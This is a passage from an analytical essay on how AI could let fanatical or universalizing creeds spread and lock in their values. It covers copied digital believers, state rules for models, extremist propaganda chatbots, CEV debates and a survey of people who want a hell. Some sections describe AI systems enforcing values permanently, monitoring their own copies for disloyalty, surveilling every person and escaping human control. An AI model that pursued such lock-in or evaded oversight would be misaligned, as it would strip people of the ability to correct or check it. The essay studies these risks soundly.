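Creating new believers might eventually be easier than persuading existing people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the consequences if software could have experiences, desires and interests that matter morally. Anyone with enough computers could copy such a mind quickly and exactly, so population changes that take humans centuries might take a fraction of a lifetime. If 1,000 digital believers doubled in number every month, there would be more than 8 billion after 23 months. The Amish would need 460 years to grow by the same factor at their current rate.

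A copy of an AI believer starts out with exactly the beliefs of the original, whereas Amish parents can't be sure that their children will stay in the faith. The copy's owner could also delete it and replace it with a newer version.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy has to either give up one person, one vote or regulate the copying. Otherwise the richest party could manufacture a majority. They suggest, for example, that the law might limit the political power of illegally copied minds, even if those minds mattered morally as much as others.

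They also think that digital populations would make conquest more tempting. Massacring a human population destroys much of what the country produces, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the computers intact and keep all of their output. A ruler who wanted everyone to share his faith could replace unbelievers with believers at no economic cost.

All of this is speculative. Nobody knows whether software can have experiences, and AI systems can't vote anywhere. A creed also might not count copies of an AI system as converts. A missionary who wants to save human souls gains nothing from software that recites prayers, while a utilitarian who wants as many happy minds as possible might see copying as the ideal method. But copies could work as officials or pose as supporters online without having minds or votes.

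### How universalizing actors use AI now

Religious organizations have mostly used AI to teach and translate. In 2023 the technology company Longbeard launched Magisterium AI, which answers questions using Catholic Church documents. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released a chatbot priest named Father Justin. Within days the group made the character a layman because users had objected to, among other things, the chatbot's offers of absolution. Bible translators, who want everyone to have scripture in their own language, use machine translation for first drafts, which people then check.

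A few religious technologists have larger hopes. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, took a leading role at the Christian technology company Gloo in 2025. That October he told the *Guardian* that his life's mission was to work on technology that would improve everyone's life and hasten Christ's return. His aim is universal, but building a chatbot for churches is missionary work in Nozick's sense, because people are free to ignore it.

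Governments have gone further, since they can regulate what other people's models express. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must test that their models refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and at most 5% of those they should answer, so a developer can't comply by making the model avoid politics entirely.

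The Chinese rules don't cover services offered only to people abroad, but a model trained to follow them can behave the same way when people abroad use it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is part of a rival government, but anyone can download the models and check the result.

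A US executive order of July 23, 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and identified diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Companies could still sell other models to everyone else. The order is much weaker than the Chinese rules, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to change its model for all its customers.

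The same day, another order set up a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, and the government's AI Action Plan called for leading open models "founded on American values". Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Both governments want other countries to adopt their technology, but they also have ordinary commercial and military reasons for this. States that imposed their institutions on others usually had such reasons too. A country that buys the technology can still adjust the models or buy from someone else.

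Extremists have used AI mainly for propaganda. In March 2024, after the Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, its supporters began circulating news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Early that year, the far-right social network Gab released dozens of chatbots, including one that played Adolf Hitler. *Wired* found that Gab had instructed its main chatbot to deny the Holocaust.

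There is also some evidence that AI has helped with attacks. In May 2025 a man who thought it wrong to bring anyone into existence bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He might well have found the same information elsewhere. None of these cases shows that AI has yet brought an extremist group many recruits, territory or power.

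### Who controls the strongest models

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released. A religious movement or a small state that uses one of these companies' public models depends on a supplier who can refuse a request or close an account. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Their developers can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, and users can retrain them for almost any purpose.

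Being some months behind the leading AI models hardly matters for persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues started with a small open model that shifted people's views by about 6 points. They then had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect to about 9 points, matching a much larger commercial model, and a sect with a few computers could do the same.

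The gap matters far more for coups and economic dominance, which depend on being ahead of everyone else. Rivals can catch up in several ways. A company that sells access to its model lets competitors train their own models on its answers, and Forethought notes that just announcing how well OpenAI's o1 model performed made it much easier to reproduce similar systems. Someone who stole a model's files would have the complete model at once, but would still need enough chips to run millions of copies, and most fanatical groups couldn't buy or hide that many.

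If nobody catches up, the leading companies gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the most persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Those decisions now rest mostly with a few American companies, which must obey American law, and Chinese companies, which answer to the Communist Party. The theocrat in the 2040 case could download a model today that preaches capably, but to get an AI army or a dominant economy, he would have to take over one of these companies or governments, or build a rival to them.

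## How values could be made permanent

Lock-in is a state in which some values keep control for so long that change becomes very unlikely. Lasting a long time isn't enough. The religion of ancient Egypt lasted some three thousand years, but new rulers could always have ended it, and eventually a Christian empire closed its temples. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has even odds of surviving for 69 years. For even odds of surviving a million years, that yearly chance would have to be below one in 1.4 million.

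Lock-in also differs from path dependence, in which an outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) imagines either the United States or China dominating the world after the invention of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the future could still be better or worse depending on who won. Conversely, if every surviving society would end up with the same values, those values could be permanent regardless of what people do now.

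*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines the moment of lock-in by what an extremely well-informed observer would predict. Before that moment, powerful actors might end up with many different values; afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Values can be locked in even if it's still possible to change them, as when a dictator could relax his laws any day but never will.

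### Storing, obeying and defending

Finnveden and his co-authors assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but they don't assume superintelligence. They argue that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The institution would need a record of its values detailed enough to settle questions that its founders never thought of. Writing can't do this very well. The Bible, for example, contains too little for us to work out what its writers would think of a new technology, and we can't ask them. But a stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

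Digital records can also avoid decay, because computers can compare copies and repair the ones that differ. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of an error at a given place between checks, and each repair uses the majority version. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. These odds hold only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

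Making sure that AI systems keep following the record is harder. They have to learn to cope with a changing world, and learning might change their values, particularly if those values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for every important decision. Several fresh copies could review the evidence in different orders and then debate it, while others monitored the more experienced systems for signs of disloyalty.

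If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep them from hearing it. It could even ban philosophy or stop technological progress. An incoherent creed could last this way, as long as nobody was allowed to examine it.

The three authors are least sure of this part of the argument. They admit that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but they think a dominant institution would find this easier, since it could ban competing AI and take as long as it liked over testing. They think it is more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

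The remaining threat is disruption from outside the system. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight for years, but nuclear-powered machines could keep running until it returned. People are a more serious threat. The institution could assign one loyal AI to watch each person full time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers roughly as powerful as a human brain, so watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But the price of computing falls quickly, and a hundredfold drop would cut the cost to about 7% of that output. The institution might not even need to watch everyone, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

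All of this assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It is also an argument about feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they couldn't change later, and that most people might reach similar moral views if they thought for long enough. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society there could stagnate. Surviving for trillions of years would require space travel and some luck with aliens, and they think there is at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

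### Undying rulers and designed successors

MacAskill thinks that several developments this century could make values last, and that they might all arrive within a few years or decades of AGI. One is a constitution that AI enforces. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could check that the other's military and police AI was built to obey the treaty. This would solve the commitment problems that Powell thought were behind many wars. Followers of a creed who were too weak to conquer their rivals could also use such a treaty to secure a permanent place among them.

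Rulers might also stop dying of old age. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and her half-sister Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass and later executed scores of Catholics. If Mary had been ageless, England might have stayed Catholic for much longer. But most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending aging would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Long life would make much more difference for a ruler whose army could not desert him.

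A mortal ruler could still preserve his values by designing his successors. Totalitarian states have so far faced a dilemma, which Caplan described on Econlib. They can keep future leaders loyal by isolating them from the outside world, but then the country falls dangerously behind its rivals. If a ruler could choose his successors' values directly, they could study foreign science and stay loyal.

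A dictator could also design his subjects. MacAskill expects that most people in a future dictatorship would sincerely support it because someone had designed them to, so the regime might not need censors or secret police. Parents in free societies could do something milder by choosing their children's values. If moral progress happens partly because children reject some of their parents' beliefs, this might end it. A zealot could even alter his own mind so that no evidence would ever make him doubt his religion.

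Nobody would need all this technology at the start. A government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to find a way to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, 17 of them would add up to more than a million years. A government with a 5% chance of failing in each period would have only a 42% chance of surviving all 17, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. The process leads to permanence only if each period is also much safer than the one before.

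### Ruling everything or ruling a share

A creed that ruled only a small share of territory would have neighbors who might invade it or tempt its people away. Its permanence therefore depends on defense dominance, which means that territory is much easier to hold than to take. MacAskill thinks this might be true of settled star systems. Groups could then keep whatever they had at the start for as long as they liked, whether they got it by arriving first, winning an auction or signing a treaty. The race to settle space might also begin early, because he estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy we can reach.

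Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, has described AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between galaxies. If Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, attacked the Milky Way with lasers, its gunners would see each target as it was 2.5 million years earlier. Their beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moved unpredictably would be safe. Missiles could steer, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defenders would only have to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

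The defender's advantage is smaller over shorter distances. Defenders would have less than six months' warning of a missile fired at the same speed from the nearest star to the sun. Neighboring star systems may therefore be much harder to defend than neighboring galaxies, and a creed with a few systems inside someone else's galaxy might not be safe. The analysis also assumes the defenders have spread out. A civilization that stays on planets, or on structures around stars, is an easy target.

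Millidge argues that a civilization that attacked another would lose more than it could gain. Wiblin makes an exception for an attacker that values destroying the other civilization for its own sake, as a fanatic might.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that weapons will eventually overcome every defense. Someone might release self-replicating machines that hunt down all life, or trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible, but if it is, even tiny risks would add up. If 100 million independent star systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of triggering it, the galaxy would have a 50% chance of being destroyed within about 7,000 years. In that case, nobody could permanently hold even a small share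 of the galaxy unless some authority watched everyone closely enough to prevent the disaster. That authority would be well placed to lock in its own values.

If small shares can last, they matter because space is so large. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach and suggests that groups might divide them in rough proportion to their power when settlement begins. One percent would be about 10^20 systems. A small share may also be much easier to get. Suppose fanatics have a 0.1% chance of ruling everything and a 20% chance of permanently ruling 1%. If the harm they do is proportional to their territory, ruling 1% accounts for twice as much expected harm as ruling everything. Total rule would still be worse if it happened, because it would leave no room for others to build good societies.

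Some people would apparently use their share for punishment. In a survey of 1,084 people for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan favored building a hell, if there isn't one already, where the wicked would suffer for eternity. They also chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all these answers. Endorsing an imaginary hell has no consequences, so the survey probably overstates how many people would build one.

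*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a wonderful society doesn't seem ten times better when it is ten times larger, whereas a hell does seem about ten times worse. On that view, a small territory full of torture could outweigh everything good outside it. Its owners could also use it for blackmail, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups might alter their own minds so that they would carry out their threats. If the territory's defenders always win, nobody could rescue the victims.

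### Objections to permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) accepts that AI might be immortal but denies that this would do much to make its values permanent. Firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, and their values often change a great deal. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson thinks one set of values could take over the world permanently only if a single AI improved so fast that it left everyone else behind, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

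It is reasonable to doubt that one AI will become far more capable than the rest, but that doubt applies mainly to how a creed would come to rule everything. A treaty or a coup could lock in values in one country without any AI gaining such a lead.

Hanson's other worry, in *Will World Government Rot?*, is that large systems decay. Programmers keep patching old software until its parts are so entangled that they have to throw it away and start again. Laws become more complex in the same way, and older firms grow more slowly. He also cites research by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Restoring an AI system from an original copy would undo this kind of damage but also erase what the system had learned. That loss matters less to an institution that has stopped the world from changing, so it can start afresh more often than one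 trying to keep up with change. Hanson later conceded, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a world government that was competent but had bad values.

A more general argument against permanence is that no group stays the same forever. Nobody has ever had much central control over culture, and cultural change and competition might change values a great deal even if every AI did what its owner wanted. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether institutions that never die and have conflicting values would evolve by natural selection. They might, but if none of them ever changed, the winner could only be one of the original institutions, and its values would then be permanent. The argument against permanence is stronger if institutions keep founding new ones that differ from themselves.

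Aliens could end even a regime that would otherwise last forever. Hanson expects Earth's civilization to meet competitors in roughly a billion years, so he says that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues think aliens are the most likely cause of an eventual collapse. But a billion years is more than three thousand times as long as our species has existed, so this limit would be no comfort to people living under the regime. The regime might also survive the encounter if defenders have the advantage in space.

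### Whether creeds would split

Universal creeds have rarely stayed united. In 1529 Martin Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg to unite their movements. They agreed on fourteen of fifteen points, but not on whether Christ's body was physically present in the bread of communion. Both relied on the same Bible, and neither recognized anyone who could settle what it meant.

AIs in different places might gradually acquire different values and end up in conflict. To prevent this, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that one central source interpret an institution's values. Every other AI would try to do what that source wanted and ask it about unclear cases.

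The closest human equivalent to making an AI the sole interpreter of a value system may be the Bahá'í faith, whose founder named his eldest son in writing as its only authorized interpreter. The son later named his own grandson. Relatives challenged both men, but the groups that broke away stayed tiny. The papacy has a more mixed record. In the late 1300s, arguments about what the pope said gave way to arguments about who was pope. The cardinals elected a pope in 1378, regretted it within months and elected another. A council tried to end the dispute in 1409 by choosing a new pope, but the two existing claimants refused to resign, so there were three until the next council settled the matter.

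Changing a creed's rules can also split its followers. In the 1650s Patriarch Nikon ordered Russians to cross themselves with three fingers instead of two and revised their service books to match Greek ones. Many believers decided he had abandoned the true faith, and communities of these dissenters, known as Old Believers, still exist. An AI institution that used fresh copies to check experienced ones could have a similar dispute, because a fresh copy might reject a ruling that made sense only with knowledge of how the world had changed.

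On one planet, the institution could settle such a dispute with a vote among copies. Sending a question across the Milky Way and receiving an answer could take 200,000 years, so distant regions would need their own interpreters. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regions' founders could agree in advance on a procedure for settling differences if the regions ever met again. That would work as long as both sides still trusted the procedure and each other's copies of it.

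Copies would lack some of the usual motives for a schism. Many German princes who became Protestant also gained the Church's land, and an AI built only to serve the creed would have no such motive. An institution with overwhelming power could also crush any sect that appeared. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill puts the death toll at about 200,000, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

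A single AI interpreter would therefore probably prevent most new splits among the people it governed. But the existing branches of a religion are unlikely to agree on one interpreter. Sunnis and Shiites, for example, would each want an AI trained on their own tradition, and each AI could preserve its side of the quarrel indefinitely. Without such AIs, believers sometimes stop caring about these quarrels. In 1973 most of Europe's Lutheran and Reformed churches agreed to share communion, though Luther and Zwingli had failed to reach such an agreement in 1529.

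## Whether reflection would soften such values

Protestants took more than four centuries to reconcile after the quarrel at Marburg. A ruler with superintelligent AI could do as much thinking in far less time, and he might give up the worst parts of his creed before he made any permanent decisions.

This hope rests on idealized preferences, meaning what someone would want after learning more, thinking longer and becoming more like the person they want to be. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. A friend would stop him, because he wouldn't want the drink if he knew what it was. Perhaps an AI could do the same for the theocrat in the 2040 case, who wants heretics to suffer but might not if he knew everything the AI knows.

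### One person or all of humanity

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a way to build this idea into AI. The AI would work out everyone's idealized preferences and act where those preferences agreed.

The "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) refers mainly to agreement among different people, so strictly speaking humanity has a CEV and a single person has only an extrapolated volition, though people now often use "CEV" for both. The theocrat would be one person among eight billion if an AI extrapolated all of humanity, but if it extrapolated only him, nobody else's values would counter any cruelty that remained after reflection.

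Even one person may not have a single set of idealized preferences. Suppose someone likes the feeling of heat in his mouth and then learns that high temperature and chili peppers both cause it. He might come to value either one, both or neither. In his essay, Yudkowsky called this unpredictability "spread" and wanted the AI to look for what the possible outcomes had in common.

Extrapolating a group's wishes seems safer, since kind people might choose a good life for everyone and selfish people might not care what others do as long as they are left alone. But the result depends on how the AI combines those wishes. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticizes PCEV, a version in which delegates bargain on everyone's behalf.

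A small minority that wants to harm others could gain great bargaining power if, for example, failed talks would hand the universe to one person chosen at random. Suppose 99% of people want a paradise, worth 1 to each of them, and 1% want a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim. If the talks fail, the majority can expect 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe, so they would accept almost any deal the 1% offered. The 1% would lose most of this power if the AI did nothing when talks failed, and the post argues that many other designs also avoid the problem.

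### The optimistic case

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argued for trusting even a dictator's idealized preferences. He asked what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, faced no threat to his power, and could learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka thinks the vast majority of people, including most bad ones, would want a world full of happy and fulfilled people, though he doesn't think all intelligent minds end up with the same values.

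His main reason is that dictators do many cruel things to stay in power. A leader who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whether or not he enjoys it. Putin probably likes being admired, but his admirers don't have to suffer for him to be admired.

This explains some kinds of cruelty better than others. If Caplan is right that most totalitarian brutality was meant to remake people, a secure ruler might still want to remake them. One reader of Habryka's post pointed out that Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he began the Great Terror of 1937, though he may not have felt safe.

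Habryka also expects people to give up false beliefs, because true beliefs are useful, people know this, and hardly anyone would choose to stay wrong about something that affects the whole future. On this view, a ruler who hates a group because he blames it for a disaster would learn the disaster's real cause.

Finally, he thinks that suffering on an enormous scale requires an unusual motive. It probably wouldn't happen by accident, because a mind or machine designed from scratch for some purpose wouldn't need to suffer. The ideal "cow" for producing meat, for instance, would be a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing. Revenge usually wouldn't be enough either. A ruler might torture a hated enemy forever, and thousands of others as well, but few people would want to create trillions of copies of an enemy to torture.

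Several readers disagreed about Bob. One described a hatred that no amount of pain can satisfy, so that once Bob was suffering as much as possible, the only way to hurt him more would be to make copies of him. Another asked why a ruler who wants real people to be happy would settle for unfeeling imitations as his victims. If he cares whether his friends have real feelings, he may care whether his enemies do too.

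Habryka put the chance that Putin takes real pleasure in others' suffering at about 3%, and was more than 90% confident that a future based on Putin's idealized preferences would turn out fine. But he made an exception for people fanatically devoted to a belief system, who he thought might ruin the future. He wasn't very worried about them because he doubted they could function in a competitive position of power. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the careers of Hitler, Lenin and Mao. So even if he is right about Putin, his argument is much less reassuring about the theocrat.

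### A believer who wants to believe more

Idealizing a theocrat's preferences may not help if he wants above all to be more devout. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) explains that a believer who thinks God has already revealed the truth sees no room to improve on it, and would see any learning that led him away from it as corruption.

The truth would also hurt the theocrat, who would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him this by changing the world to fit his beliefs. People have tried to do that without AI. Yigal Amir murdered Yitzhak Rabin, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

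Yudkowsky was more hopeful in his 2004 essay. He suggested that terrorists skilled enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also have the humility to include the whole world in the extrapolation instead of giving the AI a list of commandments. Althaus and colleagues reply that terrorists could steal the technology without learning any humility. They do suggest a way to get a fanatic to agree to honest inquiry: telling him that if he is right, more knowledge can only confirm it.

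*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka from May 2026, argues that the result of reflection may depend on the order in which someone gains new powers. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge of economics and psychology, he might realize that Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed them for, and give up his antisemitism. But if he first gained the power to modify his own mind, he might worry that learning would make him less of a Nazi, and fix his ideals in place before he learned anything else.

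Neither giving a person knowledge first nor correcting his biases first is clearly neutral. Starting with knowledge seems safer, but a biased person can misread whatever he learns, and correcting his biases first would already change his mind.

A reader objected that locking in your values is strange and foolish, and that a superintelligent adviser would warn you against it. It would be foolish for someone who hated Jews only because of a factual mistake, but it makes more sense for a believer who thinks losing his faith would send him to hell. In the same discussion, someone proposed a milder safeguard, under which your future self would have to persuade a saved copy of your present self before making certain changes. This might stop a decent person from gradually turning into a monster, but it would also let the saved copy of a fanatic veto his reform.

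The May post's guess was that between 5% and 50% of people would still hurt others after becoming all-powerful and perfectly secure. One reader thought only about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and perhaps 10% of those likely to gain such power. Another thought under 5% of people would want large-scale suffering after reflection. Nobody offered data for any of these numbers.

The ruler also might never reflect at all. An intent-aligned AI can just do what he currently wants, and many people have little interest in examining their values. Habryka replied that Putin understands that intelligence is useful and would have centuries to become smarter. But Putin could become much smarter about achieving his goals without ever questioning them.

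### When the doctrine goes but the punishment stays

If the theocrat wanted sinners to suffer only because God commanded it, he would have no reason to punish them after learning that there is no God. But a reader of Habryka's post suggested that hell might have become his picture of a just world. He would then still want hell to exist, and might conclude that someone other than God had to build it.

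Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist who denies that people have free will, opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy of torturing Hitler. A lifetime of studying behavior has not removed the urge, but he rejects it and is adamant that he would never want to act on it. Reflection may change which urges people approve of long before it changes the urges themselves, and idealized preferences depend mainly on what people approve of.

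Many thoughtful people approve of some punishment for its own sake. One reader objected to calling people monsters for valuing justice even when it involves suffering. The May post's author agreed that punishment proportional to the harm done seems fair. But endless pain is out of proportion to any finite crime, so a ruler could believe in retribution and still reject hell.

Religious thinkers have disagreed for centuries about the fate of the damned. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus and colleagues quote Thomas Aquinas and Jonathan Edwards, who had studied the question about as carefully as anyone and both thought that seeing the damned suffer would add to the happiness of the saved. Yet many later Christian scholars have concluded that God will eventually save everyone, or that the wicked will cease to exist. Althaus and colleagues know of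 no serious theologian who has proposed that people build a hell themselves.

### How many people want a hell

The six-country survey by Althaus and colleagues gives some idea of how common such wishes are. They questioned 3,082 adults and analyzed the answers of 1,084. One item was the proposal that people should build a hell if there wasn't one, "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two others were about a system that would cause deserving people unbearable pain forever.

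The percentages below count only people who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

| Statement | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

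Most people in the Chinese and British samples were atheists or agnostics, so wanting a hell doesn't seem to require believing in one. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, so plenty of people who wanted a hell must have had unremarkable scores.

The researchers dropped almost two-thirds of the participants. Those kept had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. They also had to avoid gross contradictions, such as saying that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved endless pain. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed. Even among those, 51% wanted to create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and about 10.5% met all three conditions. In a stricter analysis of 748 people, the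 answers were similar but somewhat less punitive.

Online panels also don't represent whole countries. On one platform the researchers used, 39% of American participants were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on another, a figure much closer to those from representative surveys. People who are paid per survey also have a reason to hurry. The researchers suspect that many participants treated the hell question as little more than a chance to express disapproval of evil people.

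Althaus and colleagues reply that with powerful enough AI, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a survey. This is a good reason to worry about a ruler who acts on impulse, but the survey measured what people say in a few minutes, and Habryka's claim is about what they would want after thinking for a very long time. A better test would give people weeks of argument and information, then measure how many still wanted a hell.

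### Whether people want evidence to change their minds

Habryka's argument also depends on people wanting true beliefs. Althaus and colleagues cite research by Gordon Pennycook and others in which 19.2% of participants leaned toward disagreeing with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". They also cite the World Values Survey, in which about 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion when it conflicted with science. More than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts.

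Someone who answers that religion is always right presumably thinks it is the better guide to the truth, so these answers don't show that people would rather be wrong. He might change his mind if he learned that religion wasn't the better guide, but he has ruled out one of the main ways of learning this. Kurt Wise, a creationist who earned a doctorate in paleontology at Harvard, wrote that if all the evidence in the universe turned against creationism, he would be the first to admit it, but he would still be a creationist because that was what he thought the Bible taught.

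### People who left and people who became firmer

Habryka wrote that a large share of people in fanatical movements leave or mellow when their social environment changes. He cited no studies, but there are well-known examples. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which picketed soldiers' funerals, and she ran its Twitter account. A Jewish blogger she argued with online asked how the church could demand the death penalty for gay people when Jesus had said that only someone without sin should cast the first stone. She couldn't answer, and she left the church in 2012.

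The blogger found a contradiction between two things Phelps-Roper already believed, without trying to disprove the Bible, and she had come to like him. An AI could look for such contradictions far more patiently, which is encouraging. But unlike Phelps-Roper, who was a young woman without power over her critics, the theocrat can silence people who disagree with him.

A trusted authority can sometimes persuade someone whom evidence has not. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippine jungle for nearly 29 years after the Second World War, dismissing leaflets and newspapers about Japan's surrender as enemy tricks. He gave up his rifle in 1974, after his former commander flew in and relieved him of duty. If a fanatic trusted his AI as Onoda trusted his commander, it might be able to convince him that he was wrong, but he might equally conclude that someone had tampered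 with it.

Further study can also make people firmer in their views. The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb studied in the United States from 1948 to 1950 and came home more hostile to the West. He later spent about a decade in prison, where he wrote much of a long commentary on the Quran and became more radical. His last major book inspired generations of jihadists. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, also Egyptian, wrote a manual that al-Qaeda used in its training. But in 2007 he published a book from prison that rejected most of the violence he had once justified. His former allies said his jailers had pressured him.

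Both men knew their scriptures well and had years to think, yet they moved in opposite directions. We can't tell from a handful of lives which direction is more common, especially since people who leave a movement are more likely to write books about it than people who stay. But these cases do suggest that knowledge and time aren't enough to soften someone's values. It may matter more whom he talks to and what he would lose by changing his mind. A ruler with obedient AI would control whom he talks to, and would have more to lose than almost anyone.

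### A fanatic's future or no human future

Habryka concluded that people should worry much less about a bad person controlling the future than about a future with nothing of value in it. Some of his readers said they would rather humanity went extinct than let Putin control superintelligent AI.

This disagreement is partly about probabilities and partly about values. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, and the future under a ruler is worth 1 if it goes well and −k if it becomes a hell. If the chance of hell is p, his rule is better than an empty universe only if k is less than (1 − p)/p.

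| Chance of hell | His rule beats an empty universe if hell is less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad as the good future is good |
| 3% | 32 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 50% | 1 time |

Someone who thinks nothing can make up for endless torture will prefer the empty universe at any of these odds. Habryka considers that view confused. He asked whether you would turn down a wonderful life if it included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. A reader answered that the comparison assumes both that long torture is just many short moments added together and that one person's happiness can make up for another's agony. People can reject either assumption without being confused.

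Outcomes between paradise and hell are also possible. A selfish ruler might use most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small circle of people around him, whom he could terrorize. Habryka expects even selfish rulers to want children, who would want children of their own and eventually fill the universe. A fanatic might fill it with obedient believers whose lives were pleasant but narrow, an outcome most people would probably prefer to extinction.

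*CEV: a utilitarian critique* includes the argument that even humanity's CEV could do more harm than good if a universe full of paperclips would contain much less suffering than the one CEV would produce. That condition may not hold, since an AI with alien goals might also create minds that suffer. An AI that got rid of humanity would also kill the people alive now. One reader would rather have no new paradise than one containing a single victim of the longest possible torture, but was less sure when existing people's lives were at stake.

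Whether people expect reflection to soften such values affects which risks they would accept. Habryka used his answer to argue against America racing to build AI before China does. If a future under Xi Jinping would probably be good, he argued, beating China isn't worth a greater chance that AI escapes everyone's control. Someone who expects the wrong ruler to create a hell has more reason to race, but also more reason to fear research that makes AI obedient to whoever owns it. Habryka would rather nobody built superintelligence for a long time, so that nobody had to make this choice.

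## The long reflection and who may take part

Toby Ord and William MacAskill also want humanity to wait. In what they call the long reflection, a secure humanity would postpone irreversible choices while it worked out what it should value. The future would then depend on what billions of people concluded together instead of on one ruler's change of heart. But some of those people have already decided what they want for everyone, and would end the discussion if they could.

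### The proposal

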